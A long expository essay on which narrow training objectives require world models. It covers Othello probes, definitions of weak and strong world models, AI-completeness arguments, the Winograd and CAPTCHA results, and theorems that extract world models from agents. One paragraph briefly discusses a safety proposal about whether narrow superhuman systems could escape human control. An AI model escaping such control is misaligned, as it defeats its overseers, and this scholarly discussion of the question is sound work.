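# Which narrow training objectives require general world models

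## What does it mean for a training objective to demand a world model?

A training objective is the score that a machine-learning system is trained to improve, such as its error in predicting the next word of a text. Most training objectives are narrow, meaning that one number measures success at one task. Some systems trained this way still seem to acquire a world model, which is information inside the system that represents the situation its data came from. Researchers disagree about which objectives require a world model, which only allow one, and how much of the world such a model represents.

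A program trained only to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello receives text such as "d3, c5" and is never given the board. In Othello, a player places a disc so as to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, and a move is legal only if it traps at least one. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, which the list of moves never states. To do its job perfectly, the program has to make its answers depend on the state of 64 squares. A thermostat only has to compare the room's temperature with its setting. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) described one that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting and on when it is a degree below. He ascribed just three beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and none about the weather or even about whether the heat is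 on.

### Objectives, losses and states

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. Training feeds it examples, computes a loss that measures its error on the training objective, and adjusts the numbers to lower that loss. The Othello program gives every square a probability of being the next move. Its loss on each move is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the move the player made, and training lowers the average loss over many moves. If the players choose at random among ten legal moves, the best a predictor can do is give each one a probability of 1/10, for a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. The best possible loss is usually above zero because the data are partly random.

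The state of a system is the set of facts that determine what can happen next. In Othello, it is the contents of every square and whose turn it is. The transition function is the rule, possibly involving chance, that gives the next state from the current state and an action. A learner often sees neither. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the usual set-up as two probability rules. One gives the next state from the current state and action, and the other gives a possibly partial observation from the state. The learner gets the observations and has to infer the state and the transition function from them.

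How much of the state a model has to recover depends on the question. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a representation good enough to decide whether a drawer will open can leave out the texture of the wood but must record whether there is a latch. An objective demands only the distinctions that affect its answers, which may be far fewer than a person looking at the same scene would notice.

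### Weak and strong world models

*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) divides a world model's work into state estimation, which infers the present state from past observations, and state transition, which advances that state in time. This division matches two senses of the term, a weak one in which a world model represents the state of its environment and a strong one in which it also predicts how that state changes.

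Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the weak sense a formal definition. A world w produces data through an observation function α; for Othello, α turns a game into a list of moves. The early layers of the network, f₁, turn the list into internal activity, from which the later layers compute a prediction. The network contains a world model if there are two simple functions, φ and g, such that

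φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

Here φ maps the state of the world to a simplified description, such as the colour of each disc, and g recovers the same description from the network's activity. In experiments, g is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. The probe must be simple, because a complex enough one could compute the board from the moves by itself, so its success would reveal little about the network. The equation only needs to hold approximately. Li and colleagues note that the best-known Othello network mixes a board model with brittle rules of thumb.

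The definition would still admit trivial cases, so they add conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can extract it from the raw input. Tic-tac-toe fails this condition because marks never change once made, so the move list already gives the board. In Othello, later moves can flip discs. The problem can be harder to notice with physical measurements. By a theorem of the mathematician Floris Takens, a window of 2n + 1 successive readings from an n-dimensional system generally contains a distorted copy of the system's full state. A network that predicts the next reading may then seem to have discovered a state that was already in its input.

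A world model is "emergent" only if it is also absent from the output. If a network has to print the board, a board inside the network is "almost forced by the task", so finding one is no surprise. Finally, a world model is "causal" only if changing it changes what the network does. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative text when that neuron was fixed at zero and positive text when it was fixed at one.

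None of this covers the effects of actions, which Li and colleagues left to future work. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, put them at the centre. On their definition a world model has to support queries about what would follow if someone intervened, and they grade such models by capability:

- A Predictor is accurate one step ahead, or a few.
- A Simulator takes a starting state and a series of actions and returns a whole trajectory. The trajectory must stay coherent over its horizon (how many steps ahead a task requires a system to predict or plan), change in a sensible direction when the actions change, and obey the laws of its domain.
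- An Evolver also revises its own model when the evidence shows that its predictions keep failing.

A weather emulator can count as a Simulator even though it contains no planner. The strong sense of "world model" is the older one, used in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and reward. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) lists its standard components as a transition model, p(next state | state, action), an observation model and a reward model, but says that many tasks fit these formulas without serving the purpose of a world model.

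The definitions can disagree about the same system. Li and colleagues imagine a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. The Simulator tests check only the output trajectories, so a table filled in from complete data would pass them. A network with a readable internal board state but no rule for flipping discs would meet Li and colleagues' definition but not Chu and colleagues'. Examining a system's internals has a clear advantage for judging what an objective demands, because two systems with identical scores on familiar cases can behave very differently on unfamiliar ones, and the scores alone cannot distinguish them.

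### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that a task "needs" a world model can mean any of the following:

1. The best possible score requires a world model.
2. A good score requires one.
3. Training in practice produces one.
4. The task permits one: a system with a world model would score well, but so might a system without.

The claim about the best score is mathematical, and it holds only if the system's size is limited. With unlimited memory, a table of every possible game would achieve the best score in Othello, just as it would in tic-tac-toe. Othello has far too many games for any real table, so a network has to compress them. Even then, the best score strictly requires only that the predictions vary with the set of legal moves. Showing that a network achieves this by representing all 64 squares requires separate evidence.

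A program can predict Othello moves fairly well without tracking the colour of the discs. Every legal move is next to an occupied square, so the program could spread its probability evenly over the empty squares that touch an occupied one. This is a shortcut, a rule that scores well on the training data without representing the state that produced it. The move list shows directly which squares are occupied, and the rule ignores colour. Suppose that in some position 14 squares qualify and 10 of them are legal. The shortcut's loss is ln 14, about 2.64, and the best possible loss is ln 10, about 2.30. Blind guessing among the 60 squares on which players can ever move gives a loss of ln 60, about 4.09. In this made-up position, the shortcut achieves about four fifths of the possible improvement over blind guessing. Anyone who claims that a good score requires a world model should therefore specify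 what loss counts as good.

Mathematics about ideal scores does not settle what training produces, which is an empirical question. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps, so it can miss a solution that exists. It can also arrive at a world model when a shortcut would have scored nearly as well. To tell a world model from a shortcut, researchers use probes and out-of-distribution tests, which use cases that follow the same rules as the training data but are unlike it. A shortcut that depends on patterns specific to the training data tends to fail on such cases.

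McCarthy's heating system shows how a task that permits a world model can come to require one. His house was too hot upstairs, and he wondered which thermostat was wrong, but the cause was a valve that had stuck open. He then imagined a controller that would represent far more about the thermal state of the house and detect when its actions had failed. On ordinary days, that controller and the simple thermostat would keep the rooms equally comfortable, so the task permits the richer model without requiring it. If the test includes enough stuck valves, the simple thermostat will do worse. Whether a world model is required therefore depends on both the task and coverage, meaning the share of possible situations that the training data includes.

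### Fidelity and breadth

A world model can be accurate but narrow. Fidelity is how closely a model matches its domain, and breadth is how much that domain includes. An Othello board has 64 squares, each empty, black or white, so 102 bits are enough to record any arrangement of discs, and one more bit records whose turn it is. A network that tracked those bits without error would have perfect fidelity, but its model would cover only the state of an Othello game. A rough model of human affairs, though wrong about many things, would help with contracts, novels and family quarrels. A general world model is broad in this way, covering many domains and serving tasks the system was not trained on.

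European regulators already treat capability and generality separately. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the rough test for a general-purpose model is whether it was trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained on chess or weather with ten times that much computation doesn't qualify if it can perform only a narrow set of tasks, however well it performs them. A speech transcriber trained with the same amount of computation doesn't qualify either, although it produces text. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, that a very capable system can be very narrow and a less capable one can be less narrow.

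The word "narrow" is ambiguous because it can describe either the training objective or the resulting system. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) objects to calling language models narrow just because they only predict words, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities that a single training task produces a surprisingly general system. A model trained to predict Othello moves has almost the same form of objective, predicting the next item in a list, but its lists come from a far smaller world.

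Some authors include breadth in their definition of a world model. Zhu takes the word "world" to signal knowledge that is useful across many environments and tasks. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) goes further and defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built with finite computing power and able to handle every kind of sensory data. By that definition, even a perfect model of an Othello board is not a world model. The choice of definition is partly a matter of wording, but a reader who has the Shanghai definition in mind will infer far too much from a report that a game-playing network "has a world model".

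### Whether strong narrow systems are possible

If an objective can require high fidelity without breadth, engineers can build systems that surpass every human in one field and know little outside it. A prominent safety proposal depends on this possibility. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a narrow system, even a superhuman one, could not by itself escape human control if its developers chose a domain that gave it no expertise in areas such as persuasion and hacking. The argument holds only where top performance in the chosen domain does not itself require a working model of people and computers. The possibility of such narrow systems also matters for proposals to ban superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports a US bill, unlikely to pass, that would permanently outlaw systems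 exceeding human cognitive ability. Society would give up much less under such a ban if specialised systems could deliver most of the benefits.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes to build along those lines, with expert systems trained on curated material in their own fields and an orchestrator that breaks up each user's request and routes the pieces to them. The experts might well stay narrow, but the orchestrator has to interpret whatever people ask for, so it could still need a good deal of breadth.

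*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) also provides some direct evidence on whether narrow training suffices. In its toy task, a network had to report whether the number of ones among 16 particular bits, hidden in a string of 64, was odd or even. None of 40 networks learned this task within two billion examples when trained on it alone, but 27 of 40 did when the training also included four easier tasks, each covering 4 of the 16 bits. The networks probably learned the four easier tasks first and then combined their answers.

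This is evidence about what training produces, but it falls far short of showing that narrow skill needs general knowledge. The extra tasks were pieces of the hard one, and Michaud and colleagues call the set-up "fairly contrived", noting that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad body of text. They also tested whether skills could be removed once they were no longer needed. On a related toy task, they trained networks on two unrelated families of skills, then tried to delete one family by removing neurons. Often the two families had become entangled, and the unwanted skills came back after a little retraining. When they first applied a penalty that pushed unneeded groups of connections towards zero, they could remove the unwanted skills permanently.

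## What did AI-completeness arguments claim, and how have they fared?

Long before anyone could run experiments on narrow training, researchers argued from examples that some tasks that look narrow require solving all of artificial intelligence. They called these tasks AI-complete, a term that Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, traces to Fanya Montalvo in the 1980s. In his 1987 thesis, *Daydreaming and Computation*, Erik Mueller called daydreaming another AI-complete problem, meaning that anyone who could solve one AI problem could solve all the others.

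Montalvo modeled AI-completeness on NP-completeness, a concept from the theory of computation. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as it can check whether a timetable avoids every clash. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly rewrite every other problem in NP as a case of it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP.

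The analogy was loose at first. In 1991 the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, defined an AI-complete problem as one that requires human-level intelligence to solve, and gave vision and natural language as examples. Its evidence was that every attempt so far had failed to handle the amount of context required, which doesn't prove that these problems require human-level intelligence.

Much of that track record came from expert systems, programs that apply handwritten rules. According to Mallery's *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1988), they had 300 to 15,000 rules, and a moderately complex one took about two years to build. They worked in small parts of a field, called "microworlds", and failed suddenly outside them. When people have to type in every fact, a task that might require any fact looks as hard as the rest of AI combined.

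### The box in the pen

The best-known argument of this kind predates the term "AI-completeness." In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) imagined a story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator usually has to pick one. Readers pick the enclosure at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are, and neither the dictionary nor the rest of the story contains that information.

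Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation, had suggested that a machine could settle an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already know about the world. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". Both contain the same words, so a program that chooses a meaning for "pen" from the nearby words will get one of them wrong.

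When colleagues proposed giving the machine the missing facts, Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he dismissed as fanciful. People know a practically infinite number of facts, most of which they infer when needed. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

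His conclusion was more careful than its reputation suggests. He admitted that he had "no idea how often" such sentences occur, and that a whole article might contain none. He argued that as long as they sometimes occur, a service promising the quality of a good human translator will need a human editor. He also warned against what he called the "80% fallacy". A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible renderings. A program that settles all but four words, with three options for each, leaves only 3⁴ = 81. Those last four words may still take many times the effort of the other sixteen, even though the program seems to have done nearly all of the work. Two years later Bar-Hillel (1962) was less guarded, and predicted that autonomous translation even of scientific texts "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

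In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made entirely of such sentences and named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had published an early example. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" means the suitcase. The two versions share almost all their words, so word association should not help. Here too the reader needs to know something about sizes.

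### Two attempts at a formal theory

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, propose a model of computation in which an ordinary program can consult a human helper. They measure a problem's difficulty by the work left to the human and the work done by the machine. In the simplest version, the human answers any question in a single step. In others, the human takes time, makes mistakes with some probability, or does better when paid.

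Suppose a program has to hold a conversation of n sentences and passes each one to a human helper. If the helper remembers the conversation, both do work proportional to n. If the program has to resend the whole conversation so far each time, it transmits 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 sentences, or 210 for a conversation of twenty. If reading takes time, the helper's work grows just as fast.

Measuring human work gives AI progress a common unit, as intended, so researchers can ask how much of that work a new program removes. But the measure is zero for both a chess program and a translation program if they run without human help, however different the knowledge they contain.

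Yampolskiy modeled his definition more closely on NP-completeness. He imagined a function, HumanBest, combining the abilities of every human mind. A problem is AI-complete if HumanBest can solve it and a fast algorithm can convert every other problem HumanBest can solve into it. His first example is the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation. Any problem HumanBest can solve can be converted into the test by asking the machine the problem as a question and reading its answer. He then extends the result to other tasks by converting one into the next. A system that answers questions as well as people do could take the Turing test if it had access to the earlier conversation. A system that understands speech could answer written questions, since text-to-speech software can read them aloud.

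The first step is flawed because a machine can pass for human without being right. A person might also answer a hard question with "no idea." The conversion works only if the machine has to match the best human answer to every question, and a task defined that way already includes all the others.

Yampolskiy argues that chess is not AI-complete because a starting position can encode only a little information. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, which makes about 237 bits, or thirty characters of text. But capacity can't be the whole explanation. A position on a full-size Go board can hold about 570 bits, enough for a short question, yet no arrangement of stones makes the best move depend on the size of a toy box, because the best move follows from the rules alone. A game can therefore be extremely hard to compute without requiring knowledge of anything outside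 the game.

### Hiding a question in a translation

Translation differs from chess because a text can be about anything. The following construction turns any yes-or-no question into a translation exercise. Take the question of whether the thousandth prime number is below 8,000, and write:

"Anna bet that the thousandth prime number was below 8,000, and Bruno bet that it was not. The winner was delighted."

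French marks the winner's sex, so the last sentence is "La gagnante était ravie" if Anna won and "Le gagnant était ravi" if Bruno won. The thousandth prime is 7,919, so Anna won, and a translator who uses the masculine by default gets it wrong. The exercise has to require the natural wording, because a translator could otherwise avoid marking the winner's sex with a phrase like "the person who won".

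The same argument works for bets about subjects other than prime numbers, such as contract law, the plot of a novel or the size of a playpen. Ten bets in a row have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of winners, enough to identify one answer from a list of 1,024. Converting a question into a text to translate is also fast, since it only requires inserting the question into a fixed template. Flawless translation of every possible text is therefore at least as hard as answering every yes-or-no question that people can answer.

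Language models have made it routine to pose other tasks as text prediction. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) gives the example of a text that begins "The Italian translation of 'The cats saw the dogs.' is:". A model has to translate to predict the next word well, and a user can pose almost any task this way. The paper adds that a good overall score does not guarantee that a model will do these tasks well.

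### One reward in a rich world

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) made a related argument in *Reward is Enough*. They hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, the training objective in reinforcement learning. In their argument, the breadth of these abilities comes from the environment rather than the reward, so even a very simple reward can require many abilities if the environment is rich. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, memory to find them, language to learn from conversation that a mess is coming, and social skill to persuade small children to make less mess. Maximising reward in Go requires only knowledge of Go, because the environment contains nothing else.

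Published replies have mostly concerned the reward. Vamplew and colleagues (2022) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single number represents conflicting aims, such as usefulness and safety, poorly, and that agents should track several rewards separately. Abel and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some tasks, no reward based only on the current state and action specifies the intended behaviour. Both papers give good reason to doubt that one number can specify everything people want from a machine, but neither shows how much an agent must know to earn a given reward.

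The argument is weak where it relies on "maximisation", because an agent can do fairly well without maximising its reward. A robot that washes up every evening will have a clean kitchen on most days, even if it never speaks to the children. Silver and colleagues also use the example of a squirrel, which has to find nuts, remember where it hid them and deal with rivals. But squirrels live in the same rich world as people and manage without language. Such an environment rewards general abilities, but many animals get by in it with few of them. Silver and colleagues also offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need before the broader abilities appeared.

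### Rare cases and average scores

The pen sentence, the bet and the kitchen robot each show that some cases of a task require knowledge that could come from any domain, but they don't show that a high average score on the task requires it.

Complexity theorists distinguish a problem's worst case, its hardest instance, from its average case, an instance drawn at random from some source. NP-completeness is about the worst case, and programs easily solve many everyday instances of NP-complete problems. AI-completeness was modeled on NP-completeness and is also about the worst case, but engineers train and test systems for average performance.

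Suppose that a share ε of cases needs open-ended knowledge. A system without that knowledge gets every other case right and guesses on these, succeeding with probability c. Its average score is

1 − ε(1 − c).

If one sentence in a hundred is like the pen sentence and each has two possible readings, ε is 0.01, c is 0.5 and a shortcut scores 99.5%. The remaining half a percentage point is the headroom, the part of the score that no shortcut can reach. A system needs knowledge of objects such as toy boxes to score 99.9%, but not to score 95%.

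An average-case definition has existed since 2003, when Luis von Ahn and colleagues wrote one for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. As Yampolskiy quotes it, an AI problem consists of a set of instances S, a probability distribution D over them and a function f that gives the right answers. A program A solves the problem to the level δ if, within a time limit,

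Pr[A(x) = f(x)] ≥ δ, for x drawn from D.

Under this definition, the question "Does translation require general intelligence?" is incomplete until someone specifies D and δ. The answer is surely no for weather bulletins with δ = 0.95, but probably yes when δ is close to 1 and the texts are chosen by an opponent who knows the trick with the bets. If one mistake can kill someone, as with self-driving cars, the score should give rare cases far more weight than their share of the total.

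### How the predictions turned out

The first of these claims to fail was about chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was a program "of general intelligence", which might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after an earlier match that Kasparov won, points out that the program could not answer questions such as what checkmate was or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis still thought that Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to look for the machine's weaknesses, but that approach was not enough to win in 1997.

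Go took longer. In *AI-completeness*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Chow (2007) called the Go programs of the day "hopelessly bad" but conjectured that no two-player strategy game that people can follow is AI-complete. Shipman (2007), in a reply with the same title, thought that if any existing game with formal rules was AI-complete, it was Go. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which could only play Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Superhuman play at both games therefore requires no general knowledge, though this doesn't settle how good a model of the game itself a player needs.

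Chow, however, defined the term unusually. He called a problem AI-complete if the *methods* that solve it would also produce a solver for any other problem that requires intelligence. By that standard, Go is a less clear failure, because DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, announced in 2024, combined a learning algorithm descended from DeepMind's Go programs with a pre-trained language model. Another of Chow's candidates was first-rate original mathematics. AI systems now produce it, and the methods behind them also produce systems that translate and write code, so that guess has held up rather well.

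Translation, by contrast, reached useful average quality without general intelligence. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu and colleagues (2016) reported that Google's new neural network, trained on pairs of translated sentences, cut errors on simple isolated sentences by 60% on average compared with the system it replaced. The network could only translate. General language models later overtook such specialized systems. At the 2024 WMT contest, an annual comparison of translation systems, the general-purpose Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in most of the eleven language pairs.

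Bar-Hillel's forecast was wrong, but his premise that the hardest sentences need broad knowledge looks sounder. The strongest translators are systems with something like the universal encyclopedia he thought nobody could build, and they acquired it from text without anyone typing in the facts. This fits his premise but doesn't prove it, because language models also had far more data and computing power than the specialist systems. Testing a current model on the pen sentence wouldn't settle the question, because textbooks have discussed it for decades and the model was very likely trained on the answer.

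The Winograd schemas should have been a cleaner test, because Levesque meant every item to need knowledge, which makes ε equal to 1 in the formula. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result to 2018, when a system scored 57.1% against the 50% expected from guessing. In 2019 RoBERTa, a language model given extra training for the task, scored 90.1%, about what a system would score by knowing 80% of the answers and guessing the rest. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, also date the end of the challenge to 2019.

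RoBERTa was trained on a great deal of general text, so its score does not show that narrow data is enough. But it could not hold a conversation, let alone do everything a person can, so a human-like score on the schemas did not require human-level intelligence. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* attributes the test's defeat to weaknesses that systems could exploit. When a question seems to need common sense, its writer cannot easily tell whether some statistical pattern also gives the answer away. Asking systems to explain their choices might help, but it makes the questions harder to write and the answers harder to mark. The score also leaves open the possibility that RoBERTa knew something about the objects in the schemas, such as trophies and suitcases.

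CAPTCHAs were first broken by people. Yampolskiy describes services that paid workers in developing countries to solve them or rewarded visitors with pornography, a commercial version of Shahaf and Amir's human helper. Narrow networks later solved them too. Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery*, trained a network to read house numbers and found that the same approach read the hardest category of Google's distorted-text puzzles with 99.8% accuracy. Plesner and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, used an object detector to solve all the picture puzzles they tried, the kind that ask for every square with a traffic light. General models can also solve CAPTCHAs, but were less reliable at first. When the company Roundtable tested three AI agents on Google's puzzles in late 2025, the best, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded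 60% of the time, so the small specialized detector did better than a system with far broader knowledge.

The reason is that a website has to generate and mark millions of CAPTCHAs automatically, so it uses a fixed type of image, such as distorted letters or street scenes. Reading any possible image might take general intelligence, but with a fixed type, a narrow learner can train on an endless supply of similar examples.

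## When does good performance provably require a world model?

The arguments for AI-completeness showed that some cases of a task require broad knowledge, but not that a good overall score requires it. Other researchers have proved that if an agent (a system that chooses actions) performs well, it must contain certain information about its environment. How much these theorems establish depends on what "performing well" means in each.

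### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) studies regulators, which counteract disturbances to keep an outcome steady. For example, a hunter shooting at a pheasant has to adjust for variations in the bird's path, the wind and the light. Formally, the system produces an event s, the regulator responds with an event r, and the two together determine an outcome z. The best regulator is the one whose outcomes have the lowest entropy, which measures how much they vary and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

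The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best regulator responds to some event sometimes with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and these lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy of the outcomes by using the response that leads to the more common outcome more often, so it was not the best regulator. Its possible responses to any one event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome. This leaves a fixed rule that assigns one response to each event, which Conant and Ashby count as a model of the system. They concluded that a brain, so far as it regulates survival successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

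However, a fixed rule can assign the same response to every event. For example, if a valve connects a water tank to a river, a regulator that always keeps the valve shut holds the tank's level constant whatever the river does, and so achieves an entropy of zero. This regulator is a model of the river by Conant and Ashby's definition, although it would behave the same way if the river dried up. Low entropy also does not guarantee a good outcome, since a regulator that keeps the tank permanently empty achieves zero entropy too.

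Richens, Abel and colleagues make the point about constant rules in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They read the theorem as showing only that the regulator's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is deterministic, meaning it involves no randomness. Conant and Ashby themselves claimed only that the *simplest* of the best regulators are models, and allowed that more complicated ones might do equally well without being models.

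### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues set out to prove a stronger result by requiring more of the agent, which must achieve any goal it is given rather than keep one outcome steady. Their conclusion concerns a world model in the strong sense, an estimate of the transition function P, which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can always see the state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The simplest goals are to be in one of a given set of states now, at the next step, or at some point. A goal of depth n combines n of these in a fixed order. Goals can also offer alternatives. A maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

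An agent has failure rate d if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − d) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would succeed at a goal 60% of the time, an agent with d = 0.5 must succeed at least 30% of the time.

The proof relies on a kind of either-or goal. Suppose a robot stands in a doorway with a slippery floor ahead, and a step forward takes it into the hall with probability P. Its goal is either to press the red button and then reach the hall on at most k of 50 tries, or to press the blue button and then reach it on more than k. It has to return to the doorway after each try. The buttons only record the robot's choice, and any two actions can replace them in the proof. After pressing a button, the robot only has to decide how to get back to the doorway, so its chance of meeting the goal depends on whether it chose the likelier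 range of successes.

At k = 0 a sensible robot presses blue, because it will almost certainly reach the hall at least once. At k = 50 it presses red, because it cannot reach the hall more than 50 times. If P = 0.5, a perfect robot switches from blue to red at k = 25, because blue has a 56% chance of being right at k = 24 and red has the same chance at k = 25. An observer who has never seen the floor can divide 25 by 50 and conclude that P is about 0.5. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives an estimate of the whole transition function.

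An imperfect robot switches less precisely. With d = 0.5, it may press the button for the less likely alternative as long as that alternative is at least half as likely as the other. It could then switch anywhere from k = 23 to k = 27, which gives estimates of P between 0.46 and 0.54. For the general case, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

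Fifty tries make a goal of depth 101, with one sub-goal for the button and two for each try. With P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07 when d = 0 and at most 0.10 when d = 0.5. As in the slippery floor example, the true error can be well below this limit. For any failure rate below 1, the limit shrinks towards zero as goals get deeper. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must therefore contain an accurate model if it maintains that ratio on deep enough goals.

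Rare events are the exception. If P = 0.01, the limit for a perfect agent at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than P. The chance of no successes in 50 tries is 61%, so a perfect robot would press red for every k, as it would if reaching the hall were impossible. A robot can therefore perform perfectly at that depth without knowing that the event can happen.

The procedure for extracting the model uses only the agent's choices and is the same for every agent and environment, so the information must come from the agent. A complex probe would not guarantee this. Richens and colleagues state, however, that the theorem does not show that the agent uses this information to plan.

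A bigger reservation concerns the goals. The proof requires competence only at the either-or goals of depth n, but there are still a lot of them. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transitions, and with about 50 values of k for each, that makes about 100,000 goals. Each goal in effect tests the agent on one transition probability, so doing well on all of them comes close to demonstrating knowledge of the whole transition function. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) says that this class of goals "feels unnatural", which is a fair criticism.

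### The test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested their method on a randomly generated environment of that size, in which each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, and used a simplified version of the procedure to reconstruct the transition function from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000.

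Deeper goals also reduced the average error, which for the most experienced agents fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, then hardly changed. At every depth the agents failed completely at some of the goals, so their worst failure rate was 1. The method worked even though the theorem guarantees nothing at that failure rate.

But all these agents had an explicit world model from the start, since each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there. It does not test whether an agent trained only by trial and reward would acquire one.

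### Agents that look one step ahead

The error bound divides by n − 1, where n is the goal depth, so it is useless for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues proved that no better bound exists for agents whose goals all concern the next state. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. If two buttons light a lamp equally often, an agent that always presses the left one is optimal whether the lamp lights 1% of the time or 99%, so nobody could work out the probability from its choices. An agent that chooses well one step ahead therefore needs no world model in the strong sense. The result does not cover systems that have to state the probabilities themselves, such as next-word predictors, even though they also look only one step ahead.

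### Changing the environment instead of the goal

The earlier paper *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) kept the goal fixed and varied the environment. It proved that an agent able to make good decisions after a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model. A causal model is a diagram of which variables influence which, together with probabilities. It can be used to calculate what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a certain value.

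Suppose a forecaster bets on rain after looking at a barometer. In past records, low readings and rain go together, which fits the true explanation but would also fit a world in which the needle caused the rain. If somebody jams the needle at "low", a forecaster who adapts well has to stop relying on it. One who adapts well to every change of this kind must have worked out what causes what. The proof again works by finding the point at which a decision flips, this time by mixing different changes in varying proportions.

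For a perfect agent, these flips determine the diagram and the probabilities of every variable that affects the agent's score. If the agent has a small regret, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak influences may be missing from the diagram. The theorem excludes a few finely balanced environments, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of the payoff but not its average.

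The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent's decisions must not affect the environment, which suits a forecaster or an image classifier but rules out a robot. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan later extended the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. The theorem also in effect assumes that the agent is told what has changed, because it assigns a separate policy to each change.

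Richens and colleagues compared the two theorems and found that handling new environments takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals. When two parts of a state change at the same time, the transition function does not show which influenced the other. An agent can achieve every goal without knowing this, but still make mistakes when someone interferes with one of those parts.

### Random choices, hidden states and average scores

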